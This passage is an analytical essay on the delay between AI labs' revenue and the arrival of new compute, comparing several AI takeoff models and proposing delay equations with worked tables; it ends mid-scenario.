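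The increase from $600 billion to $856 billion is easier to interpret because it took only five months. New agreements with cloud companies account for at least part of it. Mint reported that OpenAI's spending on compute had caused tension between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its finance chief, Sarah Friar.

The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI had to buy expensive compute at short notice in 2025 because demand exceeded its forecast. The cost of running its models quadrupled that year, and its gross margin fell from 40% to 33%, against a target of 46%. This is the opposite of what happened to Anthropic. Underestimating demand increases profit only if customers pay more than the lab's emergency compute costs, or if the lab leaves some of the demand unmet.

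Amodei said in the interview that some competitors seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks"* takes this as a jab at OpenAI, which had announced deals for over 30 gigawatts when Anthropic was planning about ten. Despite these deals, OpenAI was still very short of compute in September 2026, according to a New York Times report relayed by 鲍 and 张 in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*. By November its revenue was also well below its projections. Because of the delay, a lab can be short of compute today and still have ordered too much for 2028.

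### Why the lag is hard to estimate from data

A natural way to measure the total lag is to compare a lab's revenue with its compute and see how far one trails the other. This fails when growth is steady. Let revenue $R$ grow at a constant rate $g$, and let compute $K$ be proportional to revenue $L$ years earlier:

$$K(t) = k\,R(t-L) = k e^{-gL} R(t)$$

Compute is then also proportional to current revenue, so a longer lag with a larger $k$ produces the same data as no lag with a smaller $k$.

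Suppose revenue triples every year until 2027 and then stops growing. One lab installs 0.1 gigawatts per billion dollars of current revenue. Another installs 0.3 gigawatts per billion dollars of the previous year's revenue. A third installs 0.9 gigawatts per billion dollars of revenue from two years earlier.

| Year | Revenue | Compute with no lag | One-year lag | Two-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
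| 2025 | $10 billion | 1 GW | 1 GW | 1 GW |
| 2026 | $30 billion | 3 GW | 3 GW | 3 GW |
| 2027 | $90 billion | 9 GW | 9 GW | 9 GW |
| 2028 | $90 billion | 9 GW | 27 GW | 27 GW |
| 2029 | $90 billion | 9 GW | 27 GW | 81 GW |

The hypothetical labs are indistinguishable before 2028, but by 2029 one has nine times as much compute as another. A takeoff model fitted to years of steady revenue growth can therefore match the past perfectly and still be badly wrong about what happens when revenue stalls. A real lab would cancel whatever orders it could once revenue stopped growing.

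Even a break in the trend reveals the lag only if the buyer didn't expect it. A lab that expected revenue growth to slow in 2028 would have ordered less compute in 2026, and its compute would level off at the same time as its revenue. An outsider might conclude that there was no lag.

Anthropic's first quarter of 2026 was a real surprise, but it is hard to use to estimate the lag. Anthropic rented some compute within weeks and ordered more for 2027 and later, so its response has no single lag. Other buyers were also increasing their orders, which lengthened everyone's wait. Anthropic's compute also doesn't fit the equation for any lag $L$ of one to two years. *AI: Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint* (Parekh, 2026) gives the company's capacity as 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and 5 in 2026, growth by a factor of 3.6. Revenue had grown tenfold in both 2024 and 2025, so a lag in that range would have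 meant roughly tenfold growth in compute.

The dates of individual contracts, deliveries and openings are better evidence, though they leave out the part of the lag before the order.

### When scarce compute limits revenue

Compute also affects revenue, because a lab cannot sell answers that it has no chips to produce. If $D$ is the revenue that customers would pay for at current prices, $S$ is the compute available to serve them and $r$ is the revenue each unit of it can support, then:

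$$R = \min(D,\; rS)$$

When compute is scarce, revenue follows $rS$, and nobody observes demand $D$. Anthropic told investors that customer demand had consistently exceeded its available compute, and OpenAI called compute "a product constraint" in its memo. Parekh, citing The Information, says Anthropic gains $1.3 billion for every month that capacity arrives early.

A shortage of compute makes the lag even harder to estimate. If sales jump whenever a new data center opens, compute will seem to lead revenue, although the lab ordered the data center because of earlier sales. The shortage also makes demand hard to forecast. Revenue understates demand, but adding up the unmet demand at every lab would overstate it, because a programmer who reaches a limit on Claude may switch to ChatGPT.

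The limit is partly the lab's own choice, since it decides how much compute to keep for research. Anthropic restricted its customers while using at least two-thirds of its compute for training, research and internal work. Moving some of that compute to customers would have increased sales immediately, though it might have led to a worse model later. A takeoff model that holds research's share of compute constant would leave out this option.

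Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter shows why it is hard to decide how much compute to order. Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and other products is approaching saturation. Mowshowitz blames weaker models and perhaps the season, and expects growth to pick up again. The usage limits suggest that a lack of compute also held sales back, but the survey behind them can't show whether they came from a shortage or were ordinary plan allowances. Anthropic should order more compute if a shortage was the main limit, because new capacity will bring in revenue, but less if customers were losing interest, in which case it may already have ordered too much.

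## How existing takeoff models handle the delay

Most takeoff models take the growth of compute as given, so AI revenue cannot affect it. One model calculates compute from investment, but it makes fast growth expensive, whereas a real buyer would have to wait for the compute. None of these models has labs earn revenue, order compute with it and receive the compute later.

### Spending growth with a limit

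In his *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson (2023) asked how long it would take to go from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. The answer depends on "effective compute", the computing used to train the largest model, adjusted for better algorithms. Before considering how much compute full automation would need, Davidson guessed that it would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20%. He would not have been surprised by a factor of 10 or of 100 million.

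How quickly AI crosses that gap depends on how fast effective compute grows. For a first calculation, Davidson took growth rates from Bio Anchors, an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra. Spending on the largest training run, computing per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each grow by about 28% a year. Once a training run costs 1% of US GDP, roughly $300 billion today, spending growth falls to 3% a year. Crossing the gap takes 11 years at the faster rate and 15 at the slower one.

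The limit slows spending, but any money companies spend becomes compute immediately. The calculation includes neither AI revenue nor chip factories. Davidson noted in a footnote that strong demand could raise AI chip prices, depending on how quickly manufacturers could produce more, but he had not analysed the size of the effect.

He did allow for a delay between capability and revenue, which would come on top of the delay between revenue and compute. A task counts as one that AI can "readily perform" if organisations could adapt their work to the AI within a year.

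Davidson's full model adds AI's own contribution to AI research, which makes progress much faster. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports his prediction that going from 20% to 100% would take about three years. The total lag can be nearly that long, so much of the compute for such a takeoff would have to be on order when it began.

With Davidson's settings, the model predicted that AI would first be able to do virtually all cognitive tasks in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and newer data move the model's prediction to the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

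### A higher price for fast growth

Epoch AI's model *GATE* (2025) goes further by letting economic output fund compute. Its core is what Epoch AI calls an automation feedback loop: investment buys compute to train and run better AI, the AI automates tasks, and the extra output funds more investment.

In one model, an imaginary planner for the whole economy chooses how much to invest to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. The planner can use all of the world's output, whether or not any AI company has earned it, so investment becomes very large. Epoch AI reported that spending on compute could exceed 10% of world GDP, about 50 times its level when the model came out.

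What restrains the planner is an adjustment cost, which makes compute more expensive the faster the planner adds it. Let $Q$ be the existing stock of compute and $H$ the compute that a dollar buys at the ordinary price. If the planner wants new compute that would ordinarily cost $I_q$ a year, it must pay:

$$I_Q = \frac{Q}{\chi a_Q H}\left[\left(\frac{a_Q I_q H}{Q}+1\right)^{\chi}-1\right]$$

By default, the exponent $\chi$ is 4 and the timescale $a_Q$ is 2 years. Let $x = I_qH/Q$ be the compute added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock. With the default values, the price relative to the ordinary price is then:

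$$\frac{I_Q}{I_q}=\frac{(1+2x)^4-1}{8x}$$

Suppose the world's compute would cost $1 trillion to buy again at ordinary prices.

| Compute added in a year | Ordinary cost | Cost with adjustment | Price multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the stock | $0.1 trillion | $0.13 trillion | 1.3 |
| 50% | $0.5 trillion | $1.9 trillion | 3.75 |
| 100% | $1 trillion | $10 trillion | 10 |
| 200% | $2 trillion | $78 trillion | 39 |

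A planner who spends only $1 trillion gets 37% more compute, and adjustment costs consume the other 63% of the money. (An example in *GATE* itself seems to be wrong. It puts the loss at around 70% for a one-year timescale and an exponent of 2, but the equation gives 27%.)

The default timescale comes from a real waiting time. A study of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020 found that they took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. *GATE* turns this wait into a price, which changes what a buyer can do. Take a buyer who wants to double the $1 trillion stock by the end of 2027, and ignore wear and obsolescence:

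| Buyer decides in | Cost in GATE | Cost with a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | $10 trillion | Impossible at any price |
| January 2026 | $3.1 trillion over two years | $1 trillion |
| January 2025 | $2.1 trillion over three years | $1 trillion |

If the delay is fixed, computing capacity ordered too late cannot arrive on time at any price, and ordering early costs nothing extra. In *GATE*, the planner can always get late-ordered capacity on time by paying enough, and planning early helps only because it spreads the purchases over more years.

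Chip production in 2026 looked more like a delay than an adjustment cost. TSMC expected its spending that year to add almost nothing to that year's output, however much customers could pay. Extra spending could still raise output from existing factories somewhat, so a moderate adjustment cost for the last few percent of output would be realistic.

The default cost also seems too high for growth that suppliers have prepared for. The *Compute Forecast* supporting AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, projects that the world's AI compute will grow 2.25-fold a year through 2027. In *GATE*, where 30% of the compute stock is lost each year, the planner would have to pay about 12 times the ordinary price to replace those losses and grow that fast. By contrast, one analyst estimated that TSMC's wafer prices were rising by about 20% a year.

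*GATE* has no pipeline because its planner receives compute as soon as it pays. If the planner stopped investing, no more compute would arrive and the existing stock would immediately start to shrink. An optional extension makes the planner uncertain about how much compute automation requires and lets it learn from results. A revenue signal would fit naturally in this extension, but the planner's new orders would still arrive immediately.

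### Lead times that grow with scale

In 2025 Epoch AI noted that models like GATE don't explicitly include steps that take a fixed time. It called dubious GATE's conclusion that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI at once. Investors don't know what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so they would rather pay for a smaller increase and see what the resulting models earn before deciding on the next one. Each round takes longer than the last because larger amounts of compute face constraints that take longer to overcome.

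| What the lab needs | Its investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major factory upgrade | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

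From the first row to the last, investment grows 10,000-fold and the lead time grows by four to five years. Epoch AI rounds this to one extra year for every tenfold increase in compute.

It then applies the rule to OpenAI, which probably had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. That stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but Epoch AI expects lengthening lead times to delay it until around 2035.

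The shift reaches five years because the extra waits accumulate. The lead time grows by only 1.8 years between $15 billion and $1 trillion, which is less than two tenfold increases. But suppose OpenAI expands in rounds of 2.2-fold, as it did each year in the past. Under the rule, the first round takes 4 months longer than before, the second 8, the third 12, the fourth 16 and the fifth 21. These delays total about five years by the end of the fifth round, when OpenAI has $773 billion of compute.

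This addition is correct only if each round starts after the previous one ends. A lab that orders in advance waits for the longer lead time only once, and it can avoid even that wait by ordering earlier. The table compares the two cases under the one-year rule and the two milder rules that Epoch AI mentions among its reservations.

| Extra lead time per tenfold increase | Total shift if rounds follow each other | Shift if orders overlap |
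|---|---|---|
| 12 months | About 5 years | 1.8 years |
| 8 months | About 3.4 years | 1.2 years |
| 4 months | About 1.7 years | 0.6 years |

The forecast for 2035 therefore depends more on how investors behave than on how long it takes to build a factory.

### Whether investors wait for returns

In 2026, the largest orders overlapped. Anthropic signed large new commitments before most of the capacity from its contracts with Amazon and Google had arrived, and work on five more Stargate campuses began while Crusoe was still building the one in Abilene.

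Revenue still limited how much the labs ordered. Anthropic, for example, kept its commitments roughly in line with its sales. Labs and their investors seem to wait for returns from the compute they are already running, but they order the next batch before they know what the last one will earn.

A related weakness of the lead-time table is that it bases each lab's lead time on the size of that lab's own investment, as if a lab that needed $300 billion of compute had to start a chip factory from nothing. TSMC builds factories for all its customers together, so the factory may already be partly built when a lab reaches that size.

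Growth had not slowed by 2026, when Anthropic's capacity rose 3.6-fold. This is weak evidence against the argument, because companies had started the slow steps needed to build that capacity when investments were smaller, and the forecast extends to 2035.

Epoch AI was confident about the direction of the effect but not its size, and it listed several reasons the slowdown could be smaller. Investors might not need to wait if better benchmarks let them predict what a model will earn. Developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and sometimes build much faster than usual, as xAI did with Colossus. A government could pay to speed everything up, and robots might one day shorten construction. Epoch AI also said it may have missed some bottlenecks, such as training enough workers, which would make the slowdown worse.

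The argument also concerns a lab's total compute. A lab can keep enlarging its training runs by taking compute from other uses. Epoch AI thought this could keep training runs growing fivefold a year for another year or two, so slower growth in total compute might take a while to show in new models.

### Compute as a forecast of its own

The AI Futures Project's model predicts when AI will fully automate coding and how quickly superintelligence will follow. In the December 2025 version, the modelers enter forecasts of compute and the size of the human workforce as inputs. The group's earlier forecast, for AI 2027, had the leading company's compute growing 3.4-fold a year, with world compute growing 2.25-fold and the company's share of it growing 1.5-fold. The company's growing share doesn't add to world compute, because its rivals' combined share shrinks.

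The newer model assumes slower growth in compute and staff, which moves the median date for a superhuman coder back by about a year. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* mentions limits on chip production, investment and energy as reasons growth could slow. The forecast can therefore allow for a delay indirectly, but sales within the model cannot change it.

The forecasters extrapolate revenue separately, treating it as evidence of how capable AI has become rather than as money for chips. Revenue of about $20 billion growing 4.1-fold a year would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, wrote that growth of fourfold or more in 2026 would point to faster AI progress, and growth of twofold or less to slower progress.

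The effect of the omission depends on the length of the takeoff. With the settings of Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence follows automated coding within a year. In that case, nearly all the compute used in the takeoff would have been ordered before it started, and revenue earned during it would come too late to add more. But the model gives a 57% chance that the process takes at least three years, long enough for revenue from the first year to pay for compute used in the last.

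The model also leaves out AI's effect on hardware research, hardware production and the wider economy. Lifland believes these could make a substantial difference within a year, despite their longer lead times. This is one reason he puts the chance of a takeoff in under three years at 60%, above the model's 43%. TSMC needs two to three years to build a factory, so to have this effect within a year, AI would first have to make construction much faster or get more out of existing factories.

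### Slower compute and the length of tasks

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) calculated how slower compute growth would affect AI progress. They measured progress by an AI agent's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do software tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. According to METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

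In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, and researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. If $Y$ is the time horizon, $C$ training compute and $E$ compute for experiments, then:

$$\frac{d\log Y}{dt} = c\,\frac{d\log(E+C)}{dt}$$

The constant $c$ comes from past data. If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon doubles every 14 months instead of seven.

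Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute by converting OpenAI's projection of its own spending to 2030 into computing power. Compute growth stays close to the old trend until about 2028 and then slows. In their forecast, AI that can do month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend suggests. AI that can do them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the old trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after compute growth slows.

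Whitfill and colleagues tested their model by comparing different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. As their equation predicts, the time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, though it flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute. They do not consider results from two families decisive. They also assume that compute is the main limit on research, which rules out AI quickly improving its own algorithms without more chips.

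The time horizon has also not kept growing at a constant rate. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives a more recent doubling time of about four months, and suggests that labs sped up progress by greatly expanding reinforcement learning, one kind of training. If growth in total compute did not speed up by the same proportion, the simple rule fails, at least in the short run.

Revenue enters this calculation only through OpenAI's projection, which presumably assumed that sales would pay for the spending. OpenAI has revised its plans several times since. The calculation also includes no delay. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that some time must pass between getting compute and releasing a model trained with it, but they leave this out for simplicity. That delay would come after energization, so it should be added to the wait for the compute.

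Two other publications describe the link to revenue in words. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that compute will keep growing exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough to justify the spending. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies may sharply reduce investment if it fails to produce revenue. Progress would then depend more on better algorithms. Neither publication gives the time between disappointing revenue and slower compute growth.

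### Compute that keeps growing during a takeoff

In autumn 2026 several economic models appeared that use compute to study how governments could slow AI development. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a takeoff that starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed this takes 18 months, a figure from the AI Futures Project. Compute doubles every six months, so it grows eightfold during the takeoff:

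$$K(t)=K_0e^{Gt}, \qquad \dot F=\phi(F)\,(xK)^{1/2}$$

$K$ is compute, $F$ is capability on a scale from 0 to 1, and $x$ is the share of compute used for capability research. The factor $\phi(F)$ grows tenfold during the takeoff because better AI does research faster. Because of the square root, a lab needs four times the compute to do research twice as fast.

In Gan's model, 45% of compute serves customers at full speed. Gan calculates how much customers value the service, but their payments don't buy any compute. The companion paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the same growth rate.

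A takeoff model can reasonably leave revenue out if the takeoff is shorter than the total lag, but then labs must have ordered the compute beforehand. If new compute takes at least 18 months to arrive, an eightfold increase within that time requires existing orders for seven times the capacity already running. A lab with 5 gigawatts, about what Anthropic had in 2026, would need another 35 on order, or somewhat less if newer chips did more with the same power. It would have had to place those orders based on a forecast, before the takeoff produced any revenue.

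The six-month doubling time may also be too short. Gan bases it on past growth in training compute, which can grow faster than a lab's total compute when the lab shifts more of it to training. Doubling every six months means fourfold growth a year, while AI 2027 projected 3.4-fold growth for the leading company. With the same equations, the takeoff would last about 22 months if compute doubled once a year, and about 32 months if it did not grow.

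A lab also gives up less by slowing down when its compute is growing. If compute doubles every six months, a lab that pauses capability research for a year has four times as much compute when it resumes. It can then follow its original path with one-eighth of its compute instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) gives the example of a lab whose slowdown would make it finish 7.5 months late without compute growth. That slowdown is equivalent to halving the lab's research compute, and with six-month doubling the lab would finish only about four months late.

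The same growth is a danger when countries agree to pause AI development. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two countries whose compute keeps growing during such a pause. If the country that is behind secretly resumes development, it needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later, so the other country has less time to notice and respond as the pause goes on. In the paper's main example, deterring a secret restart becomes too expensive after 18.9 months.

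Compute might not keep growing for that long in a real pause. For the first year or two, labs would keep receiving compute they had already ordered. After that, growth would depend on new orders, and companies would have less reason to place them if they could not train better models. They might still buy compute to serve more customers with existing models. One proposal that Gan discusses includes a five-year pause, during which doubling every six months would multiply compute about a thousandfold. It is unclear who would pay for that much compute. If orders fell, the catch-up time would shrink more slowly, and an agreement could last longer than it does in the model.

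### The models side by side

| Model | What determines compute | Does AI revenue affect it? | Where a delay enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, first calculation | Assumed spending growth, slower after 1% of US GDP | No | Up to a year for organisations to adopt AI |
| *GATE* | A planner's investment from world output | Only as part of total output | Nowhere, but fast growth costs more |
| Epoch AI, 2025 argument | Rounds of investment | Yes, investors wait for returns | One more year per tenfold increase in compute |
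| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | A forecast entered by the modelers | No | Only through slower growth in that forecast |
| Whitfill and colleagues | OpenAI's spending projection | Only through the projection | Nowhere |
| Gan | Doubling every six months | No | Nowhere |

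## Adding the delay to a model of AI takeoff

A takeoff model can include the delay with one equation that makes new compute depend on revenue from some years earlier. If buyers order according to their current revenue, a two-year lag cuts compute growth from about 3.0-fold a year to 1.6-fold. If they forecast revenue growth correctly, the lag doesn't slow growth, so the model also needs a rule for how buyers forecast.

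### The smallest useful model

Let $C(t)$ be the compute running at time $t$. Suppose that revenue is proportional to compute, that buyers order in proportion to revenue, and that each order starts work after a total lag of $L$ years. Then:

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = k\,C(t-L)$$

Here $k$ is the amount of compute that buyers order per year for each unit already running. To find the growth rate, try a solution that grows steadily at rate $s$, so that $C(t)=C_0e^{st}$. The left side becomes $sC_0e^{st}$ and the right side $kC_0e^{s(t-L)}$. Dividing both by $C_0e^{st}$ leaves:

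$$s = k e^{-sL}$$

The growth rate appears on both sides because faster growth makes the lag more costly. If compute triples every year, the revenue of two years ago came from a stock one-ninth as large as today's. A computer can solve the equation by trial and error. For $k = 1.1$ a year, the results are:

| Total lag | Growth rate $s$ | Annual growth of compute | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
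| None | 1.10 | 3.0-fold | 8 months |
| 1 year | 0.60 | 1.8-fold | 14 months |
| 2 years | 0.45 | 1.6-fold | 19 months |
| 3 years | 0.37 | 1.4-fold | 23 months |

The first year of lag causes most of the slowdown in growth. A long lag also makes growth less sensitive to revenue. If each unit of compute led to twice as many orders, annual growth would rise from 3.0-fold to 9.0-fold without a lag, but only from 1.6-fold to 1.9-fold with a lag of two years.

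The value $k=1.1$ is only illustrative. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI chips grow 3.3-fold a year, which is close to the result for $k=1.1$ without a lag. But $k=13$ with a two-year lag would also produce 3.3-fold growth.

Cunningham and colleagues include an economic loop with no lag in their model. Better AI raises output, which can mean either GDP or one AI company's revenue, and the output pays for more compute. They leave the loop out when they fit the model to data, partly because they expect larger economic loops to be slower. The equation above gives an idea of how much slower.

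A fixed lag also rules out an intelligence explosion, which Cunningham and colleagues define as AI capabilities becoming infinite in finite time. Suppose compute starts at one unit and grows at an annual rate equal to the square of the existing stock. Without a lag, compute becomes infinite after a year. With a one-year lag and a stock that had been constant until then, compute reaches 2 units after one year, 4.3 after two and 13 after three. Growth keeps accelerating, but compute always remains finite because each year's additions depend on the previous year's stock. Better algorithms could still speed up progress, since they don't have to wait for construction.

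Economists have used similar equations for other kinds of capital. *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025) describes a 2008 model by Bambi in which output depends on the capital stock of $d$ years earlier. If people in that economy invest a fixed share of output and capital never wears out, capital follows the same equation as compute does here.

The equation leaves out a lot:

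- Revenue per unit of compute is constant. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose about fivefold between early 2025 and mid-2026.
- All compute finds paying customers, however much buyers install.
- Chips never improve, wear out or run short.
- Every order takes equally long.
- Compute is the only thing that grows, so the equation says nothing about capability until a modeler connects it to one of the research loops described earlier.

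It also leaves out where the money comes from. At NVIDIA's estimate of $60 billion per gigawatt, $k=1.1$ means $66 billion of orders a year for each gigawatt running. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about $67 billion a year from up to 5 gigawatts, or at least about $13 billion per gigawatt. Investors, lenders and cloud companies have to pay most of the difference in advance, so $k$ could fall quickly if they lost confidence.

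### Ordering for the revenue at delivery

A sensible buyer orders for the revenue it expects when the compute arrives. If it expects revenue to grow at rate $g$, it multiplies current revenue by $e^{gL}$, and the equations become:

$$\frac{dC}{dt}=k\,C(t-L)\,e^{gL} \qquad\text{and}\qquad s=k e^{(g-s)L}$$

If the forecast is correct, $g$ equals $s$, so the exponential equals 1 and $s=k$. Compute then grows 3.0-fold a year whether construction takes one month or three years, because the buyer starts each project early enough to offset the construction time.

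Errors in the forecast are therefore what slow growth. But the equation understates how much they slow it, because it assumes that customers will pay for whatever compute the buyers install. Under this assumption, buyers who always expect fourfold growth get 3.7-fold growth with a two-year lag. To compare ordering rules, it is better to model demand that doesn't depend on how much compute is installed.

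Suppose demand doubles every year until the start of 2027, when it begins to triple every year. Orders take two years to fill. Some buyers order for current demand, some extrapolate the past year's growth, and some foresee demand correctly.

| Start of year | Demand | Order for current demand | Extrapolate growth | Foresee demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10 GW | 2.5 GW | 10 GW | 10 GW |
| 2028 | 30 GW | 5 GW | 20 GW | 30 GW |
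| 2029 | 90 GW | 10 GW | 40 GW | 90 GW |
| 2030 | 270 GW | 30 GW | 270 GW | 270 GW |

Buyers who order for current demand are always two years behind. Those who extrapolate do as well as those with perfect foresight until growth changes. When growth speeds up, they run short until they notice the change and receive their new orders. In 2029 they have less than half the compute they need, because they underestimated each year's growth by a factor of 1.5 for two years, and $1.5^2$ is 2.25. If demand growth slowed instead, they would have too much compute.

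Real buyers fall somewhere between these rules. Anthropic, for example, ordered for more than its current revenue but for less than tenfold growth through 2027. A modeler can represent this caution by letting buyers order for a fraction $a$ of the true growth rate:

$$s=k e^{-(1-a)sL}$$

This is the original equation with a lag of $(1-a)L$. Buyers who face a two-year lag and plan for half the growth rate behave like buyers who face a one-year lag and plan for no growth. In both cases, compute grows 1.8-fold a year. The shortened lag describes steady growth well, but when growth changes unexpectedly, new orders still take the full two years.

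### Delays in several stages

The idea that investment passes through several stages comes from *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations* (Kydland and Prescott, 1982). Kydland and Prescott wanted to explain how output and other quantities vary over the business cycle. A crucial feature of their model was that new capital takes more than one period to build. They fitted the model to quarterly US data from after the Second World War.

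In their main version, a project takes four quarters and costs the same in each. Let $x_t$ be the total cost of the projects that start in quarter $t$, $I_t$ investment spending, $K_t$ the capital stock and $\delta$ the share of capital that wears out each quarter. Then:

$$I_t=\tfrac14(x_t+x_{t-1}+x_{t-2}+x_{t-3}) \qquad\qquad K_{t+1}=(1-\delta)K_t+x_{t-3}$$

Three-quarters of the projects that receive money in a normal quarter started in an earlier quarter. Spending can therefore keep rising for a while after companies start fewer new projects. The same is true of AI capex, so a takeoff model should record orders, spending and working compute separately.

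The stages don't have to cost the same. Christiano and Todd (1996), in *Time to Plan and Aggregate Fluctuations*, point out that large projects usually begin with a long, cheap planning phase. In one survey, industrial projects took 22 months on average, with the first 7 spent on planning. In another study of 25 projects, companies spent less than 5% of the total cost in the first three months. Adding this planning phase changed the business cycle model's behavior more than lengthening construction from one quarter to four did.

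Those surveys date from the 1960s, but data centers also have cheap early stages, such as applying for a grid connection. A model with a single order date leaves out the later, more expensive decision to buy chips.

In continuous time, the easiest way to add stages is to move compute through a chain of $n$ stocks, each of which passes on a constant fraction of its contents per year. *Bifurcations in economic growth model with distributed time delay transformed to ODE* (2020) calls this the linear chain trick. If $P_1,\ldots,P_n$ are the stages of the pipeline and the average total delay is $L$:

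$$\frac{dP_1}{dt}=kC-\frac nL P_1,\qquad \frac{dP_i}{dt}=\frac nL(P_{i-1}-P_i),\qquad \frac{dC}{dt}=\frac nL P_n$$

The growth rate then satisfies $s(1+sL/n)^n=k$. For an average delay of two years, the number of stages matters little for long-run growth but a great deal for how soon an order has any effect:

| Number of stages | Annual growth | Running 6 months after the order | Running 12 months after |
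|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7-fold | 22% | 39% |
| 4 | 1.6-fold | 2% | 14% |
| Fixed two-year delay | 1.6-fold | 0% | 0% |

A single-stage delay is a poor choice for modeling short takeoffs, because it has more than a fifth of each order arriving within six months. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses a single stage to test whether investment delays could prevent very fast economic growth after full automation. When the average delay equals $1/k$, growth falls to 62% of its rate without a delay. The paper concludes that modelers can ignore this effect because other parts of the calculation are much more uncertain. That is reasonable for long-run growth, but in a takeoff lasting a few months, the delay could determine whether any new orders arrive during the takeoff.

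Delays can also produce cycles. The economist Kalecki introduced a lag between an investment decision and the finished investment. *Exogenous Versus Endogenous for Chaotic Business Cycles* (2015) describes a later model based on this idea, in which the economy is stable when the lag is below 5.4 time units but can cycle indefinitely when it is longer. In that model, a larger capital stock reduces new investment. In the compute equation, however, more compute always leads to more orders, so a modeler who wants to study repeated shortages and gluts has to let orders fall when compute exceeds demand.

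### A ceiling on chips and a separate wait for power

In the example above, buyers who extrapolated growth went from 40 gigawatts at the start of 2029 to 270 a year later. Chip suppliers could hardly deliver that much. If $S(t)$ is the most compute they can add per year, then:

$$\frac{dC}{dt}=\min\left[k\,C(t-L)e^{gL},\;S(t)\right]$$

Suppose the industry starts 2027 with 30 gigawatts of compute, and suppliers can add 20 in 2027, 30 in 2028 and 45 in 2029. Compute then reaches 50, 80 and 125 gigawatts at the end of those years. Buyers who wanted to triple their compute every year would need 90, 270 and 810 gigawatts. However good their forecasts, they can't get more than suppliers prepared for. If the amount suppliers can add keeps rising by half each year, compute growth will eventually settle at 1.5-fold a year.

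The ceiling on chip production needs its own forecast and lag, because chip factories take longer to build than data centers and TSMC plans for less demand than its customers predict.

The modeler must also decide what happens to orders that suppliers can't fill. The equation above drops them. If they wait in a backlog instead, suppliers can stay busy for some time after new orders fall. But some of the backlog may disappear if it includes duplicate orders.

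Chips and power need separate stocks. If $H$ is the capacity of the chips delivered and $E$ the capacity of powered buildings, then the compute in use is:

$$C(t)=\min[H(t),E(t)]$$

In the earlier example of a one-gigawatt site, chips took 12 months and power took 30, so no compute could run until the power arrived. A model that averaged the two delays would wrongly start the compute after 21 months.

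Idle chips are expensive. Newkirk and colleagues put the cost at $2.40 an hour, which they consider probably too low for a lab that uses its chips only for research. A model should therefore let buyers order chips after they order power, which leaves fewer chips idle but less slack if deliveries are late.

### Retiring old chips

If a constant fraction $\delta$ of the compute stock disappears each year, the growth equation becomes:

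$$s+\delta=k e^{-sL}$$

With a loss of 30% a year, as in *GATE*, and a two-year lag, compute grows 1.35-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold. A longer lag slows the growth, but compute still grows whenever $k$ is greater than $\delta$, however long the lag is.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives an equation of the same form for AI research. Improvements in AI make later research more productive, while further progress becomes harder. The improvements reinforce themselves if the gain in productivity exceeds the rise in difficulty. The delay between an improvement and its effect on research changes how fast this happens, but not whether it does. The paper's delay is half a year and covers research and development, so a takeoff model would need to include both this delay and the wait for compute.

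A constant loss rate may overstate retirement in a fast-growing industry, where most chips are still new. If every chip instead works for exactly five years, compute with a two-year lag grows by a factor of 1.52 a year, almost as fast as with no retirement. The right lifetime to assume is uncertain. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) warns that a data center's economic life may be shorter than its financing period, for example if new generations of chips arrive quickly.

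Retiring old chips also shortens some waits, because the building and its power connection remain and the replacements need only the lead time for chips. A model with separate stocks for chips and power can include this.

### Takeoffs of six months, eighteen months and five years

Suppose a lab has 5 gigawatts of compute when a takeoff begins. It had expected to double its compute every year and placed orders to match, so its pipeline covers the next two years. It rents another 3 gigawatts from other users almost immediately. It also starts ordering new compute according to its revenue, with $k=1.1$ and a lag of two years.

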